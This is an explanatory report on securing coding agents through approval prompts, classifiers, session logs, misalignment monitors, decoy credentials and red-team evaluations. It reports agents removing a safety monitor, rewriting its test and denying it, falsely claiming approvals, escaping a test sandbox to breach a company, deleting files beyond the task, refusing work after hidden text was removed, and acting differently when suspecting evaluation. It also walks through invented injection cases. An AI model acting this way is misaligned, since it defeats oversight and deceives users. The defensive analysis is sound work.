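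That rate isn't comparable with the testers' 13.6%. More than a third of the requests in Yan's study were oversteps, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and participants had just answered questions about which actions they would want an agent to take. Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly.

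In a second group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven oversteps, to the person. These participants refused 53.9% of the oversteps, so cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 brought no visible improvement. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in words, so it is easier to form an opinion about than a single command. Many of those rejections probably concern the quality of the plan rather than its safety.

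Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), even though exfiltration often depends on such access.

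Of the developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The habit was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This second gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely.

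Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners similar questions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so actual attention may be lower. In a study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that lapses in oversight often occur without the user noticing.

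Many people avoid the prompts by granting standing permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have a rule almost as broad, such as one for every Python command. It also found that 62% had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

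OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A sizable minority let Codex run any command that begins with "python" without asking. One settings file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval prompts make users less safe by pushing them to take such shortcuts. A team that relies on manual approval should check which standing permissions its developers have granted.

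### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm means production-level damage or worse, such as deleting rows from a live database.

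This comparison is observational, so auto mode may not have caused the difference. People who chose auto mode may have had different tasks, more experience or stricter company settings. Some harmful commands in the manual sessions may also have run under a standing permission, so nobody was asked to approve them.

A difference in flagging rates could even produce the whole gap. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 10. If the systems flag 159 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 417 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions contain serious harm, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions its systems flagged.

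### What the owner knows

A person can still have information that a model lacks. The owner of a system may know that a colleague still needs an old branch, or that a database labelled "test" contains real customer records. The reviewing model can't take such facts into account if they aren't in the transcript. The user also knows what they meant by a vague request, and working that out was the main difficulty for auto mode's classifier.

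People seem to use this knowledge most when an action looks serious. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee, who described an agent that asked to delete an entire C drive, asks why a deletion is necessary and prefers to carry out any justified one by hand. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets.

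Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. OpenAI is less explicit. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a set-up in which Auto-review approves low-risk actions and high-risk actions that the user has sufficiently authorised, but Codex still stops on other risky actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee.

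Careful people can also disagree about what a user has authorised. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, three volunteers independently judged whether each of 106 changes to emails, calendars and support tickets was authorised, answering yes, no or unsure. In 28 cases there was no majority for yes or no, and 75 of the 318 answers were "unsure". The majority matched the benchmark's label in 72 of the other 78 cases, and in the remaining six the volunteers were more permissive than the benchmark.

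The volunteers' disagreement shows that the wording of a request and the state of the system often don't make clear what the requester wanted. It doesn't show that users are unsure of their own wishes, because the volunteers were judging requests that somebody else had supposedly made. When the intent is unclear, a team should ask the person who made the request, since another employee would have to guess. A reviewer's error rate may also include cases on which reasonable people differ.

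### What to put in an approval request

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is a reason to ask people for few decisions, but the agent has to ask about the right ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested an instruction to stop and ask before any change that reaches outsiders or affects something the user hadn't named. Across three models, the instruction reduced the share of runs with unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but it also reduced the share of completed tasks by 13–17 percentage points, partly because nobody in the benchmark answers the agent's questions. Having the agent list its intended changes first reduced task completion by less, but clearly reduced unauthorised changes in only one of the three models.

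Letting people write rules in advance doesn't necessarily spare them these decisions. In a third group in Yan's study, participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the requests arrived, they approved 67% of the oversteps. Software also shouldn't infer rules from people's past choices, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference, as Salerno and colleagues point out.

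They recommend that an approval request state what the action will do and whether the user can undo it. The earlier request to clean up old branches shows how much a bare command can leave out. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| What the person needs to know | Bare request | Fuller request |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen | A delete command with a name pattern | Deletes 14 branches on the shared server |
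| Whether it can be undone | Not shown | Four branches contain work with no other copy |
| How it relates to the task | Not shown | You asked to "clean up old branches" but didn't mention the server |
| Where the details came from | Not shown | The pattern appears in a comment by an outside contributor |

Ordinary software should collect these facts where it can. If the agent writes the description itself, it may repeat an attacker's reasoning or leave out the detail that matters.

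A refusal also needs a clear scope. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. A request could therefore offer two ways to say no, one that rules out only this command and one that also rules out other ways of getting the same result.

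The source of a request matters most for injections because, as Kao and colleagues' user study showed, people are unlikely to find it themselves. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent operating a web browser were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they focused on the agent's chosen path and lost sight of the rest of the page. An approval request could show the relevant passage next to the action. For the extra refund, the owner would see the claim that the customer's money never arrived and, next to it, the payment record showing that it had. No study described here has measured how much this would help.

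## Reviewing logs and code changes afterwards

If an agent issues an extra refund and nobody notices at the time, the shop can still find it in the session log. A later review can't prevent the action, but the reviewer can consider everything that followed, and the agent doesn't have to wait for the review.

### What a useful record holds

Ordinary security logs record that a program started, a file changed or a connection opened. *Running Codex safely* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that defenders must still guess why the agent did it and what the user wanted. Codex can therefore export its own log, which includes users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and every network request that the agent's proxy (a program that relays its traffic) allowed or denied.

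To trace an injection, an investigator needs the user's full request, each tool output with its source, each tool call with all its arguments, the network destinations, the file changes, and each verdict from a screen, reviewer or person. An entry such as "ran a Python command" is almost useless without the arguments.

The software around the agent should write this log and store it where the agent can't edit it. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) linked log entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Each entry's hash also depends on the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the chain from there on. Someone who can replace the whole log could recompute every hash, so a team should also keep a copy on a separate system.

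### Two bad actions in one log

In this invented example, a team discovers that its build settings have leaked and that a shared cache is empty. The log of one agent session records both events.

| Step | Entry | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's request | "Find out why last night's build failed" |
| 2 | Tool output | Build log from the team's server: the shared cache is full |
| 3 | Tool output | Issue 212, comment from an outside account: send the build settings to a "diagnostics" address |
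| 4 | Tool call | Upload the build settings to that address |
| 5 | Verdict | Reviewer allows the upload |
| 6 | Network | 18 KB sent to the address |
| 7 | Tool call | Delete everything in the shared cache |
| 8 | Verdict | Reviewer allows the deletion |
| 9 | File changes | 3,412 files deleted |

The investigator traces each action back to its source. The upload address first appears in the outsider's comment, and the user never mentioned it, so the upload came from an injection. If the log had recorded only "issue 212" as the source, the investigator couldn't tell whether an outsider or a colleague had written the comment.

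The log contains no instruction to delete the cache. The agent apparently decided to empty it after the build log showed it was full, which was overstepping because the user had asked only for a diagnosis. The deletion would look more like an honest mistake if the user had asked the agent to free some space and an earlier output had wrongly listed the cache as a temporary copy.

The order of log entries doesn't prove what caused an action. If the agent uploads data to an address that appears only in one comment, that is strong evidence that the comment caused the upload, but a common command could have come from many sources. Because no user is waiting, the team can replay the session several times in a sandbox, with and without the comment, and check whether the upload stops when the comment is removed.

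The two incidents also need different follow-up. After the injection, the team removes the comment, replaces every credential in the settings file and searches its logs for other sessions that read issue 212. After the deletion, the team restores the files and adds a deny rule for the cache. The reviewer allowed both actions, so both belong in the reviewer's next set of tests.

### How OpenAI reads its agents' sessions

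At OpenAI, an alert from the security software on an employee's computer can prompt an AI triage agent to read the Codex log, including the request, tool activity, approval decisions and any network blocks. The triage agent passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behaviour was expected, an honest mistake or something to escalate. This process depends on the security software detecting something unusual, and an agent that misuses a tool it is allowed to use may not trigger an alert.

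OpenAI therefore also reads sessions that triggered no alert. In March 2026 it described a pipeline for its internal coding agents:

1. OpenAI collects the whole conversation, including everything the agent read, its tool calls and its hidden reasoning. It put the coverage at 99.9% of internal coding traffic.
2. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the user or OpenAI intended. Other monitors, some of them older models, read it too, since a model might overlook its own kind of misbehaviour.
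3. The system ranks cases by severity.
4. People review the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

OpenAI said its monitoring had found agents that tried to upload files to the public internet or to get around restrictions, but no sabotage or scheming. It said the monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported independently. That is a fairly weak test, because employees can report only what they notice.

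The coverage figure also needs qualifying. Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unread between May and July (Diario TI, *OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fixed most of the flaws they found, but the two groups had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

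NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an expanded design that OpenAI published on 29 October. For internal Codex sessions, a model now reads the recent conversation at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its context. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence. Another stage compares the transcript with network logs and other data from outside the conversation before the system decides whether to alert a person. The outside data helps because the agent's reasoning may not show what it did. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says some of its advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

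High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, but only where paging is on. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for most kinds of work, and that paging is off for internal Codex traffic. A person may therefore be slow to respond even when every session is read quickly.

OpenAI tested the new design on records of a July incident in which its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The misalignment monitors had not been active during that test. In the replay, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the monitors work this well on new incidents, a review that comes too late to stop the first bad action could still prevent the worst one. But OpenAI ran the replay itself and already understood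 the incident.

By 18 November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI has not published detection rates for the new system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its researchers' findings may not carry over to other settings. The logs also can't show what an agent would have done next if an action reviewer had not blocked it.

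### Reading the code the agent leaves behind

The code is also evidence. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes, and a reviewer can check whether the task required changing each file. For example, an agent asked to correct a date format has no reason to alter a deployment script. Reviewing the change before the team merges it into the main version of the project can still keep bad code out.

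Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a case where the diff was more reliable than the agent's report. An OpenAI employee asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy some existing code for running models without changing the current tools. The agent's change removed a safety monitor and replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. The agent didn't mention this when it reported that the work was done, and it denied removing the monitor when the user asked directly.

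No attacker was involved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agent had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. The automated tests would not have caught the change because the agent had rewritten the relevant one, so a reviewer should look early for removed or altered tests. After finding the failure, OpenAI gave Auto-review, its live check, specific instructions to block attempts to disable this monitoring.

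Four kinds of file deserve special care because a small change in them can have effects far beyond the task.

| File | Why a small change matters | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Build scripts | They run on developers' computers and build servers | New commands and downloads |
| Dependency lists | One line can bring in a whole package whose code is not in the diff | An unfamiliar name, publisher or version |
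| Workflow files | GitHub runs them automatically, often with access to secrets | New triggers, wider permissions, actions by outside publishers |
| Agent rules files | Later sessions load them as instructions | Lines that widen access or waive a check |

Workflow files have already caused damage. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) traces an intrusion at the software company to a recently enabled GitHub Action, a type of automated workflow. The action gave an outsider access to some of the company's tokens.

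The reviewer should check approvals on the hosting platform rather than rely on the agent's account of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found agents that merged changes without authorisation and falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. The team also needs the log, because a diff does not show a file the agent uploaded or a server it changed.

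### Decoy credentials and traffic alerts

A decoy credential is a fake key or password that no legitimate process uses, so the team can set an alarm for any attempt to use it. The alarm works even if neither a session monitor nor a person reading the diff detects a problem. The technique is older than coding agents, and *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) cites work on planted secrets from 2003.

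A decoy gave the first warning of the Grafana Labs intrusion. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explains that the company had placed fake keys for Amazon's cloud service among its GitHub secrets, one set for the whole organisation and others for individual repositories. The intruder copied the secrets and tested which keys worked. This triggered an alert that showed which repository the intruder had entered, and staff contained the intrusion within minutes.

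The same trap could expose an injected coding agent that sends out a file of credentials. But the alert comes only when somebody tries the fake key, and by then the real secrets in the file have leaked too.

Ghifiardi measured what decoys add to ordinary security. A small language model (4 billion parameters) acted as the attacker and tried to export protected records in 20 sessions under each of three conditions.

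| Condition | Records exported | Attacker's access cut off |
|---|---|---|
| A debug page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page no longer exists | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented every theft by itself, and the decoy added a way to detect attempts. With only 20 sessions per condition, attackers' true success rate against either defence could still be as high as 16%. Where the decoy is placed matters, because an attacker can ignore one that offers nothing it needs.

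*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) applies the idea to tools. It adds fake tools with tempting names to the agent's list and treats any call to them as certain proof of an injection, on the grounds that no harmless request leads to such a call. One of Ghifiardi's runs gives reason to doubt this. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but found a decoy key, chose it over the correct one and lost its access. This was a single run with a small model, and the bait was a key rather than a tool, but it shows that an agent can take bait without an attacker's influence. Several Grafana Labs employees also set off decoys while looking around.

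A triggered decoy is therefore strong evidence but not proof. Ghifiardi's system cut off only the client that used the key, and only for 15 minutes, which limits the disruption from a false alarm while someone reads the log.

Traffic alerts also work without a model's judgement. OpenAI lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An attempt to contact a blocked address leaves an entry in the proxy's log, even if the agent's reasoning looks innocent. But a list of destinations can't catch a leak through a permitted one, such as the GitHub pull request in the Invariant Labs demonstration.

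### What later review can't undo

A team can replace a leaked password, which makes the stolen copy useless, but it can't recall a leaked customer list. Replacing secrets works only if the team finds every exposed one before somebody uses it.

Grafana Labs ran into this limit in May 2026. It reports that it detected malicious activity from a compromised software package on 11 May and quickly replaced many tokens (Grafana Labs, 2026). It missed one in a workflow it had wrongly judged unaffected. Attackers used that token to download the company's source code and demanded a ransom on 16 May. The company then audited all changes to its code since 11 May and reports that nobody altered it, but the attackers still have their copy.

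Automatic responses can shorten the delay. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, an attacker who logged in to a decoy server had a request refused within 303 milliseconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. But an upload can finish sooner than that, so only blocking an action before it runs protects data that must never leave.

Later review is better suited to harm that the team can reverse, such as a bad code change or the deletion of backed-up files. It also suits work that a live reviewer doesn't have time for, such as working out what happened and turning missed actions into tests for the live monitors.

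### How much a sample can find

A team that can't afford to read every session can read a random share. If exactly one session among N is bad, the chance of reading it equals the share s, however large N is. With k bad sessions, the chance of reading at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − s)^k

The table applies this to 1,000 sessions.

| Bad sessions among 1,000 | Read 1% | Read 5% | Read 20% |
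|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |

The bottom row matches a rate found in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe monitor evasion and severe misreporting of success, each in around 2% of sessions. Reading 50 sessions out of 1,000 would probably turn up at least one case of either kind. Successful injections may be far rarer. If one session in 10,000 contained one, a team that read 500 of those 10,000 would have a 5% chance of reading it.

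A reviewer can also read a bad session and fail to recognise it. If reviewers recognise 80% of the bad sessions they read, reviewing 5% of all sessions catches as many as reviewing 4% and recognising every one. The team can review a larger share of its riskier work, but a small sample is still a poor way to catch rare attacks.

Sampling is more useful for estimating what a monitor misses. NDTV Profit reports that where OpenAI uses probes as the first filter, it also sends the next reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes let through.

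Suppose a monitor has flagged 40 bad sessions, and a 5% sample of the unflagged ones contains three more. The monitor has then missed about 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60, so its recall is about 40 out of 100, or 40%. With only three cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 175, which would put recall between 19% and 76%. Even if a sample of 300 unflagged sessions contains no bad ones, the true rate of bad sessions among the unflagged could still be as high as 1%.

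### Sensitive data in the logs

A complete log contains copies of much of what the agent read, including private code, customer records and any password that a command printed. Anyone who breaks into the log store gets all of it. Teams therefore need to limit who can read the logs and how long they keep them, although deleting logs early can destroy evidence of an attack discovered months later.

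Codex has a setting for whether to record users' prompts. Ghifiardi's system removed submitted passwords before it saved an event, and Grafana Labs advises teams that build their own decoys to log each decoy's ID but never its secret. Removing a secret can hinder an investigator who needs to know whether the agent sent it out. A team could instead store a fingerprint of the secret, computed with a separate private key, so that two entries containing the same secret still match.

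OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring on some customers' use of its most capable models. Diario TI notes that agreements to retain no customer data can limit the context available to this monitoring.

The logs also contain any injected instructions the agent read, so a triage agent should not have permission to change systems or send data out, even if the agent it investigates had both permissions.

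## Tests of complete agents under attack

An injected instruction does harm only if it reaches the agent, the agent follows it, and no check stops the resulting action before it runs. A detector's score covers only one of these steps. To estimate the risk of the whole system, testers have to attack the agent with its safeguards in place and count how often the attacks succeed.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

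Measuring two defenses separately doesn't show how many attacks will get past both. Suppose an input screen misses 10% of attacks and an action reviewer misses 7%. Of 1,000 injections, the screen lets 100 through. If the two make mistakes independently, the reviewer misses 7 of those 100, and 0.7% of all attacks succeed. But the reviewer alone would miss 70 of the 1,000, and all 70 could be among the 100 that the screen missed. Then 7% of attacks would succeed, the same as without the screen.

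Evaluators therefore have to measure the reviewer's miss rate on attacks that have already got past the screen and misled the agent. These attacks may be harder than average for the reviewer to catch. For example, an injection that reads like an ordinary project instruction can look harmless to the screen, and the action it causes can look authorised to the reviewer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that its injection probes and its action classifier fail independently, because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. This separation makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Checking the claim would require testing both layers on the same attacks and comparing which ones each caught, but the card gives no results for the classifier alone.

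### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack complete coding agents, and published the results in August 2026. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July. It ran each of 72 injection scenarios ten times. It had withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

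| Agent and model | Permission mode | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Claude Code, average of Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

No attack succeeded in 720 attempts per model, but the ten runs of each scenario largely repeat one test. Counting each scenario once leaves 72 trials per model. If attacks could beat auto mode in 4% of such scenarios, a test of 72 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.96⁷²), so the result is compatible with a success rate as high as about 4%. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower that limit to about 0.4%, which is too optimistic.

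Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so every tested model faced unfamiliar attacks, as Anthropic points out. Nobody had adapted the attacks to the newer models or to auto mode, whereas a determined attacker could practise on the current product.

The evaluation is very weak evidence of what auto mode adds, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it represents two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. A perfect monitor could have prevented only those two, and a poor one might also have reduced the count to zero.

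Codex started with a higher attack success rate, which fell by about 69% between full access and Auto-review. Full access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, so the drop reflects their combined effect. It is also much smaller than the 99.3% recall that Trębacz and colleagues reported for certain kinds of injection would suggest. If Auto-review had stopped 99.3% of the attacks that succeeded with full access, only about 0.13% of attempts would have succeeded. The measured rate is more than 40 times that.

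One possible reason is that Auto-review reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so some attacks may never have reached it. The attacks also differed from OpenAI's synthetic cases. Both agents used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic reports higher attack success rates against OpenAI's models on browser tasks, so 5.83% may overstate the risk to an agent that works mainly in a terminal. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test.

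### What safeguards add when the model is easier to fool

Safeguards are easier to evaluate on a model that attackers can fool. Anthropic's system card describes a browser test in its Claude Cowork product, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. With auto mode, the rates fell to 0.08% and zero. This is much stronger evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs result, although the test used web pages rather than repositories.

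For coding, the card reports only what the probes add. Shade, an automated attacker from the security-testing company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It had practised on the same scenarios, but against earlier models. The table gives the results for models with extended thinking turned on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, before and after |
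|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 and 15 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 and 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 and 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 and 11 |

The probes removed around 70% of the successful attacks against three of the models but only 9% of those against Mythos 5. The 9% figure is uncertain because it reflects a drop from about 36 successes to about 33. Still, a recall score for the probes would not reveal such a difference between models. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, the original safeguards also had little effect, lowering the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. An improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

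The last column shows how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 5 had about a 1 in 180 chance of success, yet with 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, almost a third. If every attempt in every scenario had the same chance, that number would have been about 27. The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, so repeating runs in the same scenarios can't replace testing a wider range of scenarios.

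Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is configured, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

### Testing the classifier with inserted attacks

In its exercise with auto mode, Apollo Research got around the shortage of successful attacks by inserting them into real coding sessions. The attacks didn't depend on deceiving the agent, so the exercise tested the classifier rather than the complete product. The two-week pilot used three sets of attacks, covering broad failures, exfiltration and safety-related threats.

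The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both the attacks that Apollo shared with Anthropic and those it withheld for the retest. Anthropic had used the shared ones to make its improvements, so 7% is probably too low an estimate for new attacks of the same kind. Anthropic doesn't give the starting miss rate for the withheld set. If it was also 12%, then catching half of the earlier misses and losing 2% of the earlier catches would give a new rate of:

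0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

By the same calculation, the changes would have made a classifier worse if it had originally missed fewer than about 4% of these attacks. Strengthening a monitor against known attacks can create new misses, which only a retest on both old and new attacks will reveal.

Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic, since the attacks were built to defeat the classifier. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates, but it raises a problem with counting misses. A monitor can block a risky change when the agent introduces it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops work that might never have caused harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to intervene. A monitor that waits will therefore score worse if the test counts a miss as soon as the agent introduces the change than if it counts one only when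 the agent runs or publishes it.

In the Trajectory Labs test, 0.09% of attacks worked on the agent, and in this exercise the classifier missed 7% of harmful actions. Multiplying the two rates gives about one successful attack in 16,000, but that may be far too low because Apollo's attacks didn't have to work on an agent first. The few injections that do work on a strong model are probably the ones that fit the user's task best, and the classifier may miss far more than 7% of those.

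### Newer models and conflicting rankings

The system card also reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that include coding, computer use and other tools. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance was 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6.

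OpenAI's tests put those three models in the opposite order. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The choice of attacks and tasks can evidently change which model looks safest. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. A team choosing between agents should compare them on the same tasks, with the safeguards it will use.

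Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Its remaining weakness on that benchmark was mostly in operating graphical interfaces. Most of the Haiku tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, so they mainly measure the model's own resistance.

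Small models need separate tests because, as Nakibly and Babo point out, they are the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. A good result for a company's largest model is weak evidence of how the cheaper one that reads strangers' posts will perform.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the test will underestimate how often attacks succeed in real use.

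### What a fixed set of attacks can show

A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing two products, or for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness, because every system faces the same attacks. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a low success rate is harder to interpret because a real attacker can change an attack that fails. Anthropic warns in its Opus 5 card that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security, and it has stopped reporting one benchmark because its models were at or near the maximum score.

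Willison reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that a researcher has since got attacker code to run despite auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers also misled OpenAI's reviewer. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack on auto mode wasn't a classic prompt injection, so a perfect score on a test of injected instructions would not have ruled out that attack.

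Most test sets also fix the wording of the user's request, which can matter as much as the attack. Zhu and colleagues reworded a request to set up a project's environment while leaving in place the same hostile settings file, which attempted a theft. With Codex on GPT-5.4, the theft succeeded in 17.5% to 37.5% of runs, depending on the wording. Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 38.9% of runs with the original wording, but in about 14% with each of the three vaguer ones. With roughly 40 runs per wording, chance may explain part of these differences.

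Tests need to cover harmless tasks as carefully as attacks. *CodeIPI*, a public test set for coding agents, contains 35 samples with injections and 10 without. Its April 2026 results show no false positives for any model, but ten harmless samples are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 26%.

An agent can also avoid every attack by refusing to work. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks they had found on GitHub, Sonnet 5.5 returned no answer in 16 runs and Opus 5.5 in 22. Each refusal stopped the attack but left the user's task undone. A test that counts only successful attacks would still score these refusals as good results. In four of the Sonnet runs and six of the Opus runs, the model still refused after the researchers removed the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible text.

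## Grading a task by permissions, data and reversibility

A team might accept one in a thousand injection attacks succeeding against an agent that tidies a public project's documentation, but not against one that can change a bank's live systems. Attack tests estimate how often an injection works, but the risk also depends on how much damage the agent could then do. A team can estimate that damage before the task starts, without knowing anything about the attack.

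### Six factors

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | Files the team wrote | Documentation of known packages | Strangers' issues, the open web |
| What the agent may read | A public repository | Private source code | Customer records, production passwords |
| What it may change | A throwaway copy | Files on a development branch | A live database, other people's access rights |
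| Where it may send data | Nowhere | A short list of company servers | Any address |
| Whether the team can undo the effect | An edit to a committed file | A deletion with a day-old backup | A leak, or a deletion with no backup |
| How many people it affects | One developer | A team that shares a build server | Everyone who installs a package |

Exposure to untrusted content affects how likely an injection is, and the other factors affect how much harm it could do. Averaging them would be a mistake. If an agent can read every customer record and contact any address, it could leak those records even if it scores low on permissions because it can't change anything. An agent that reads the open web all day may be harmless if it has no private data and works in a throwaway copy.

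Anthropic combined two of these factors in the scale it used to grade harm in flagged sessions. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file, and a 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. A single score works for sorting past incidents, but it can hide differences that matter in planning. For example, publishing a patient's medical record does permanent harm to one person, while a five-minute website outage affects thousands of people but is soon over.

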